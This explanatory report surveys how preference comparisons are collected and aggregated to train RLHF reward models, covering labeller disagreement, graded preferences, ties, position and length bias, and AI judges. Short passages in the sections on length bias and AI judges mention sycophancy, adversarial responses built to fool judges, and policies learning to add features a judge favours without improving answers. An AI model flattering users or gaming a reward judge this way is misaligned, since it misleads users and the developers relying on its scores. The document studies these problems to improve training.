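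Another way to link prompts is to compare answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that this should also produce more accurate labels, because those answers tend to differ more in quality. Two answers that a model gives to the same prompt are often similar in quality, and small differences are hard to judge.

In one worked case, labellers who compare answers to the same prompt are right 67.5% of the time. If the average quality of answers varies between prompts as much as the quality of individual answers varies within a prompt, the same formula predicts that labellers will be right 72.5% of the time when they compare answers to different prompts.

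Sun and colleagues tested the idea with answers from six language models and 40,000 comparisons per reward model. They used each reward model to pick one of 500 answers to the same prompt, then measured how good that answer was. Reward models trained on comparisons across prompts picked better answers.

Comparing answers across prompts helped more when the answers to each prompt were similar. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, comparisons within a prompt often failed to train a useful reward model, and adding comparisons across prompts helped a great deal. The added comparisons made little difference when the best answer was paired with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs had score differences closer to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so the benefit could be common in practice.

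However, all the labels in the experiment came from an existing reward model with random errors added. That model could score an answer about insomnia and an answer about tax on one scale, but the experiment doesn't show that people can. Human labellers might favour answers to easy questions, or to questions that interest them.

Comparing answers across prompts doesn't fully solve Whitfill and Slocum's problem either. Knowing that a medical answer is better than a piece of creative writing doesn't show whether correcting the medical answer matters more than polishing the writing. But a labeller who was shown both improvements could indicate which matters more with a simple choice. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers did something similar when they chose between whole models. Their theorem rules out relying only on choices between answers to the same prompt.

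### When labellers want different things

So far the missing information has concerned one developer's priorities. Strength also matters when labellers disagree because an answer affects them differently.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather read about something else, but the information could determine whether a poorer student can afford college.

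Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and the answers benefit the two groups as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Answer | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Leaves it out | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

If each student picks the answer that benefits them more, 80% choose the one that leaves out the grant. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on their choices scores that answer ln 4 = 1.39 higher, even though the answer that mentions the grant has two and a half times the average benefit. If the students instead rated each answer by exactly how much it benefits them, a model trained with squared error would learn the average benefits and score the answer that mentions the grant higher.

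Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when there are more than two answers, fitting scores to pooled choices ranks the answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the others. When the scores fit best, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted chance of beating each of the others, so answers with higher win rates must have higher scores.

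The Borda count can differ from a majority vote. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%, the highest of the three, even though most labellers prefer A. Every labeller ranks B first or second, which may be a good reason to favour it.

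But the result depends on which answers the developer included. Without C, A would win. A would also win if the developer added three near-copies of A, because B would then face more rivals that usually beat it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this is a realistic problem.

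The Borda result assumes that every answer can have any score and that the developer knows the true win rate for every pair. Real reward models are more constrained. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model, which adds up weighted features of a response, can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every labeller agrees on which is better. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a result that RLHF follows pairwise majorities when a single person labels each comparison. The grant example has only two answers, so the Borda count and a majority vote both favour leaving out the grant.

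Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled choices rank answers by average benefit, even when people disagree, as long as their deviations from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer. The grant example breaks this condition because one answer matters far more to some people than the other does to anyone.

Ratings solve the problem only if people use the scale the same way. If the high-income students gave their preferred answer a 10 instead of a 1, the answer without the grant would average 8 and win. Standardising each person's ratings would have the same effect, because it treats everyone's preferences as equally strong. Ratings also give people a reason to exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

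### How much average benefit can be lost

Noisy choices do contain some information about how strongly each group feels. Suppose each student follows a Bradley-Terry model in which a difference of 10 points leads to the better choice 99.3% of the time. A difference of 1 point then leads to it 62% of the time. High-income students now often pick the answer that mentions the grant, and the overall vote is almost exactly even:

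0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 0.50

The even split still hides the difference in average benefit. A low-income student's preference is ten times as strong as a high-income student's, but it moves the chance of choosing the grant answer only four times as far from 50%, because a probability can't exceed 100%. There are four times as many high-income students, so the two groups' effects on the comparisons cancel out.

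Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use a similar construction to show how much can be lost. They define distortion as the average benefit of the best possible policy divided by the average benefit of the policy that training produces, in the worst case. If benefits range from 0 to 1 and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

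when there are many possible answers. Here k measures how reliably people choose what benefits them more. The example above corresponds to k = 5, for which the limit is 2.53.

An example with 100 answers, only one of which mentions the grant, shows why no method can do better. High-income students like the other 99 equally, and low-income students get nothing from those 99. Votes on every pair of answers then split almost evenly, so even unlimited comparisons can't identify the answer that mentions the grant.

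RLHF can do worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or 6.4 when k is 5. If training restricts that movement, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. It always achieves the best possible guarantee, but it still can't recover information missing from the choices.

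Halpern and colleagues explain that one choice per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one divided between strong, opposite preferences. Two choices per person can distinguish them under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

Graded comparisons, which record how strong each preference is, are another option. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that people find it easier to call a preference strong or weak than to put a number on it, and that many data sets already record this. But the result depends on how much more the strong preferences count. If the low-income students say "much better" and the others say "slightly better", a loss that counts strong preferences three times still favours leaving out the grant, by 0.8 to 0.6. To favour including it, the loss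 would have to count strong preferences more than four times as much as weak ones.

Losses with real preferences may be much smaller than the theoretical worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people. They turned each training participant's ratings into a single choice between two coffees and trained policies on these choices. A single policy for everyone, trained with Nash learning, had an average distortion of 1.28 for whichever group did worst. A policy that took account of people's groups, defined by traits such as age or coffee expertise, reduced this to 1.08. The choices contained no noise, and the theory gives no guarantee in that case.

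Brodkey and colleagues had to use the coffee ratings to measure benefit, so their figures rely on the assumption that a given difference in ratings means the same to everyone.

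## How are comparisons collected for language models today?

Developers can recover some of the information that a plain choice leaves out by asking labellers to rank several answers, say how strong each preference is, or mark unacceptable answers separately. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all published accounts of collecting data this way, and each discarded part of the extra information before training.

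### Ranking four to nine answers

OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT saw between four and nine answers to each prompt. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the answers from best to worst, and the reward model learned from the rankings. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI used rankings to collect comparisons faster. K answers make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one ranking gives between 6 and 36 comparisons.

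These pairs aren't independent. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, the ranking also puts A above C, whether or not the labeller thought about that pair. A ranking of four answers produces six pairs, but it has only 24 possible orders, so it carries at most 4.6 bits of information. A ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairs but carries at most 18.5 bits. One misplaced answer can also make several pairs wrong. For example, putting the worst of nine answers first creates eight wrong pairs.

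When OpenAI's researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Each of nine answers appears in eight pairs, so the network trained on the same text eight times. The researchers fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one training step and averaging their losses:

loss for one prompt = −(1 / number of pairs) · sum of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

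The network then scores each answer once and uses that score in every pair. This saved computation and made the reward model much more accurate on new comparisons. Lambert points out that the averaging also stops prompts with more answers from dominating the loss. Without it, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four. Weighting the prompts equally may overcorrect, since a ranking of nine answers can hold about four times as much information as a ranking of four.

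Meta had labellers compare two answers at a time for its Llama 2 chat models, mainly to collect a wider variety of prompts (*Llama 2*, 2023). A labeller can read two answers to each of four prompts in the time it takes to read eight answers to one prompt.

### Recording how much better an answer is

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected graded comparisons for an early assistant. Labellers chatted with a model, saw two responses at each turn, and continued the conversation with the one they preferred. They marked their preference on a scale that, as Lambert notes, had eight points and so no middle option for a tie. The researchers dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

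The reward model still learned meaningful gaps between scores. On new helpfulness comparisons, labellers picked the higher-scoring response about as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicted. This shows that the scores matched the labellers' choices, but it doesn't show that those choices were right. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the labellers only about 63% of the time. The researchers hadn't expected labellers to do much fact-checking, and labellers often preferred responses with links that didn't work.

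Meta's labellers had four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta tested whether a margin loss, which demands a wider score gap for a stronger preference, improved the reward model. The small margins ran from 0 to 1 and the large ones from 0 to 3. The table shows how often each reward model scored the preferred response higher:

| Labeller's judgment | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
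|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margins raised overall accuracy by half a point at most. Accuracy was about 25 points lower for the weakest preferences than for the strongest. The margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes.

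For Llama 3, Meta removed the margin because it helped less as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta kept the four levels of preference but trained only on pairs that labellers had marked "significantly better" or "better".

A developer that discards weak preferences pays for more unused labels as its model improves. Over the 14 weekly batches of Llama 2 data, the share of "negligibly better or unsure" judgments rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell, because both responses were more often good. For Llama 3, Meta made the prompts harder after each round. It also asked labellers to improve the response they preferred, either by editing it or by telling the model what to fix. Some prompts therefore had three ranked responses, with the edited one at the top.

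### Whether to allow ties

OpenAI encouraged its InstructGPT labellers to declare ties between answers of similar quality, then dropped the ties before training. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should collect ties and finer grades of preference and train on all of them.

Liu and colleagues give each label a value between 0 and 1 and use it as μ in the cross-entropy loss. If 80% of people would prefer answer A to answer B and labellers have only two options, 80% of the labels are 1 and the rest are 0, with an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16. A third option, "about the same", has a value of 0.5. If 60% of labellers say A is better and 40% say the answers are about the same, the average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. The reward model then has less noise to fit, and they prove that this reduces a standard measure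 of its capacity to overfit.

The proof assumes that the average label equals the share of people who prefer A, whichever scale the labellers use. To make this more likely, the researchers suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. But labellers may use the phrase to describe how much better the answer is. If two answers are identical except for a typo in one, nearly everyone will prefer the clean one and call it slightly better. The training target is then 75%, when the true share is close to 100%. A developer may want the lower figure, since the typo hardly matters, but the proof no longer applies.

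The experiments didn't test this, because an existing reward model supplied the labels and a program converted them to each scale in a way that satisfied the assumption. Two small language models trained on these labels reached the following accuracy on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
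| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the third level. On comparisons similar to the training data, the labels made less than one point of difference.

A second experiment replaced some of the clear preferences with ties while keeping the number of pairs fixed. With 25% ties, RewardBench accuracy rose by 0.1 points for Llama and 1.7 for Gemma. With 50%, both models did slightly worse than with none. Ties still brought the predicted probabilities much closer to those of the simulated labeller, which matters if a developer trains a policy on the size of the score gaps. Training only on ties failed because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

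### Marking both answers as bad

A tie can mean that both responses were good or that both were bad. When Meta's labellers judged safety for Llama 2, they separately recorded whether the responses were safe. Both were safe in 47% of pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%.

Meta added a second loss that trained the safety reward model on these labels. This helped the model identify unsafe responses much more than it helped it rank responses. The share of unsafe responses that scored below a fixed threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while accuracy at picking the preferred response rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%.

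Scores from pairwise training can still carry some information about absolute quality. When three people rated Llama 2 responses from 1 to 7, the average reward score rose with the rating. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the pairwise loss, but one network computes all the scores from the text, which probably keeps these constants from varying widely.

When Meta collected comparisons of Llama 3's use of tools such as search engines, it let labellers edit one of the two messages if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from the edited message, so one bad step didn't spoil the later ones.

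### Position and length

People comparing two items can favour one because of where it appears. Some of the painting experts seemed to do this, but the HelpSteer2 labellers had only a small position bias.

Suppose a labeller picks the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time, or odds of 7 to 3. Suppose also that the better of two answers would win 75% of the time, or 3 to 1, if position had no effect. In the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so the better answer wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first (7 to 1) and 56% when it comes second (9 to 7). If a developer always shows the new model's answer first, the reward model will overvalue the features common in that model's answers.

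Showing the answers in random order prevents this. The better answer then wins 72% of the time on average, and two equal answers each win half the time. The bias still adds noise, though, which shrinks the learned score gap from 1.10 to 0.94.

A standard reward model reads one response at a time, so it can't learn to prefer the first position. A model that reads both can. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that had learned to favour the first of two replies. If s(A, B) is its score for A over B, then

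- content part = ½ · [s(A, B) − s(B, A)]
- order part = ½ · [s(A, B) + s(B, A)]

An evaluator with no position bias would have an order part of 0, because swapping the replies would only reverse the sign of the score. In this case the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. Randomizing the order balances the effect across many examples but doesn't remove it from any single score. The evaluator has to score each pair in both orders to do that.

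Length bias is harder to deal with, because swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their length. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that comparisons are more biased than single scores towards superficial traits such as length and tone, in both people and AI judges. Its source for the claim about people is a paper from 1976, which is thin evidence about chatbot answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, found that its Hindi-speaking annotators favoured longer responses especially often.

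Instructions can help keep labellers from favouring long answers. OpenAI told the labellers who evaluated InstructGPT that a helpful answer shouldn't be overly long or repeat the question. Developers can also correct for length during training. Lambert considers length and formatting habits easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

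### Comparing groups of behaviours

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool meant to get more out of each judgment by letting people compare groups. It groups clips of a simulated robot by similar behaviour. The user picks two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour.

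Pairing every clip in a group of four with every clip in a group of six would produce 24 pairs, but the program samples only six, enough for every clip to appear at least once. When the researchers used all the pairs, the policies often got stuck at mediocre behaviour.

In simulations of six tasks, a program made the judgments. Policies trained with the interactive tool earned 69% more reward on a normalised scale than policies trained on ordinary pairs. Much of this gain came from having more preferences, since the tool produced 690 on average and the ordinary method 400. With equal numbers of preferences, the tool's lead was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Group comparisons selected by an algorithm, without user exploration, did worse than ordinary pairs. The simulated user also chose groups by their true average reward, which a real user can only estimate.

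Kompatscher and colleagues then asked ten people with experience in reinforcement learning to spend 21 minutes on each method, teaching the one-legged robot Hopper to move forward:

| | Ordinary pairs | Interactive groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained policy | 648 | 1,043 |

Participants gave 87% more preferences with the groups, but they found the tool harder to use. With so few people, the difference in reward could be due to chance. The researchers recommend the tool for fewer than 200 behaviours at a time and doubt that the design would scale to language models. People can take in several clips of a falling robot at a glance, but they have to read every answer in a group.

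### Judging one response at a time

Users of a chatbot normally see a single response, so the easiest feedback to collect is a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Lambert gives Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) as an example of a method for such data. KTO trains the policy to make approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, without pairing them. This removes the need for a second response, but demanding and easygoing users can still give the same answer opposite labels.

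Another option is a rubric, a written description of what each score means. Rubrics don't eliminate position bias when an AI judge does the scoring. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shuffled the order in which a five-level rubric listed its scores. An unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time, but GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position too often and Gemma-3-27B the last. Balancing the order improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 tests, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias.

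Some preference pairs can be made without anyone's opinion of the responses. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, which a program can check. To make a pair, a developer can generate one poem with the letter rule and one without it, then store both as answers to the full request. For Llama 3, Meta used parsers and unit tests to check about a million generated coding dialogues. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, but the model corrected them after receiving the errors. Such checks have no calibration problem, but they don't cover qualities that a program can't test, such as whether the poem is good.

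### AI judges

Many developers now use language models in place of some or all human labellers. These models can score answers one at a time or compare them in pairs. Scoring ten answers takes ten judgments, while comparing every pair takes 45, or 90 if the model judges each pair in both orders.

When AI models judge answers, their comparisons tend to agree with people better than their scores do. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* attributes this to each answer serving as a reference point for the other. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) asked four AI models to score videos of robots from 1 to 5 and also to compare them. The comparisons matched human experts' rankings more closely than the scores did.

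In Wang and colleagues' training data, the scores contradicted the comparisons in 20% of pairs. The researchers trusted the comparisons and changed the scores as little as possible to match them. Suppose the comparisons put four videos in order from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores are the wrong way round, so the program replaces both with their average, 2.5, rounded to 3. This removes the contradiction but leaves a tie between two videos that the comparisons had ranked differently. A small model trained on the corrected data nearly matched the much larger model that had supplied the labels.

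Position bias is the main weakness of pairwise AI judges. In *PRIMEAPE*, the judges saw each pair in both orders. They chose whichever response came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%, so position decided almost a fifth of the verdicts. The rate varies widely between models and tasks. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that the share of choices decided by order ranged from 8% to 84% across 27 sets of AI judgments, with a median of 40%.

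Position bias shrinks when the difference in quality is large. *AgentLens* (2026) compared a strong coding agent with a weak one, and the strong one stayed ahead on all five measures when their order was reversed. Some ranking set-ups also have little position bias. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), AI judges ranked five responses at once, and a response's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, close to the 20% expected without bias. The longer response won 53.7% of the pairs implied by the rankings, a mild preference for length.

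*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two small OpenAI models gave paired answers nearly equal scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. When the same models had to choose the better answer, they often changed their choice if asked again. A forced choice can therefore make a negligible difference look like a real preference. A developer can detect this by repeating the comparison, or avoid some of it by allowing ties.

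The strongest evidence for single-answer scoring comes from *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025). In its experiments, adding features that an AI judge favored but that didn't improve the answer reversed about 35% of comparisons, versus only 9% of judgments based on scores. A policy trained against a pairwise judge could learn to add such features.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* cites research that found the opposite, that adversarial responses (those designed to fool the judge) succeed more easily when the judge scores one answer at a time. The two findings may involve different kinds of manipulation. A bizarre response that exploits the judge could be easier to spot beside a normal answer, while a superficial feature is more likely to decide a comparison between two normal answers. Developers need to test either format against the kind of manipulation that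 training is likely to produce.

AI judges can also favour text from related models. *PRIMEAPE* measured a preference of 5 to 11 points in nine of twelve combinations of judge and generator. Swapping the order of the responses doesn't help, because the judge recognises or favours the style in either position.

### What developers disclose

Comparisons remain the usual format for training, and Lambert writes that they are most often collected on graded scales. Some pairs, however, come from numerical ratings. In UltraFeedback, a public data set, the highest-rated answer to each prompt was paired with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

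Few developers reveal how they collect comparisons. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, no open model had been released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect them. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series contains the largest recent human data sets for released models. The balance between human and AI judgments is unknown for the latest models. The detailed accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta date from 2022 to 2024 and may not describe what those companies do now.

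Outsiders know so little partly because few groups can afford to collect such data and publish it. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. Such a contract might run for six weeks, and developers expect to throw away much of the data from the first batches. Many new teams use AI judgments or existing reward models instead.

Companies also collect comparisons from their users. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers and asked which is better, and the image generator Midjourney offers several images and trains on the one the user selects. Other companies may use such choices only to evaluate their models, and users can't tell from the interface how their choices are used.
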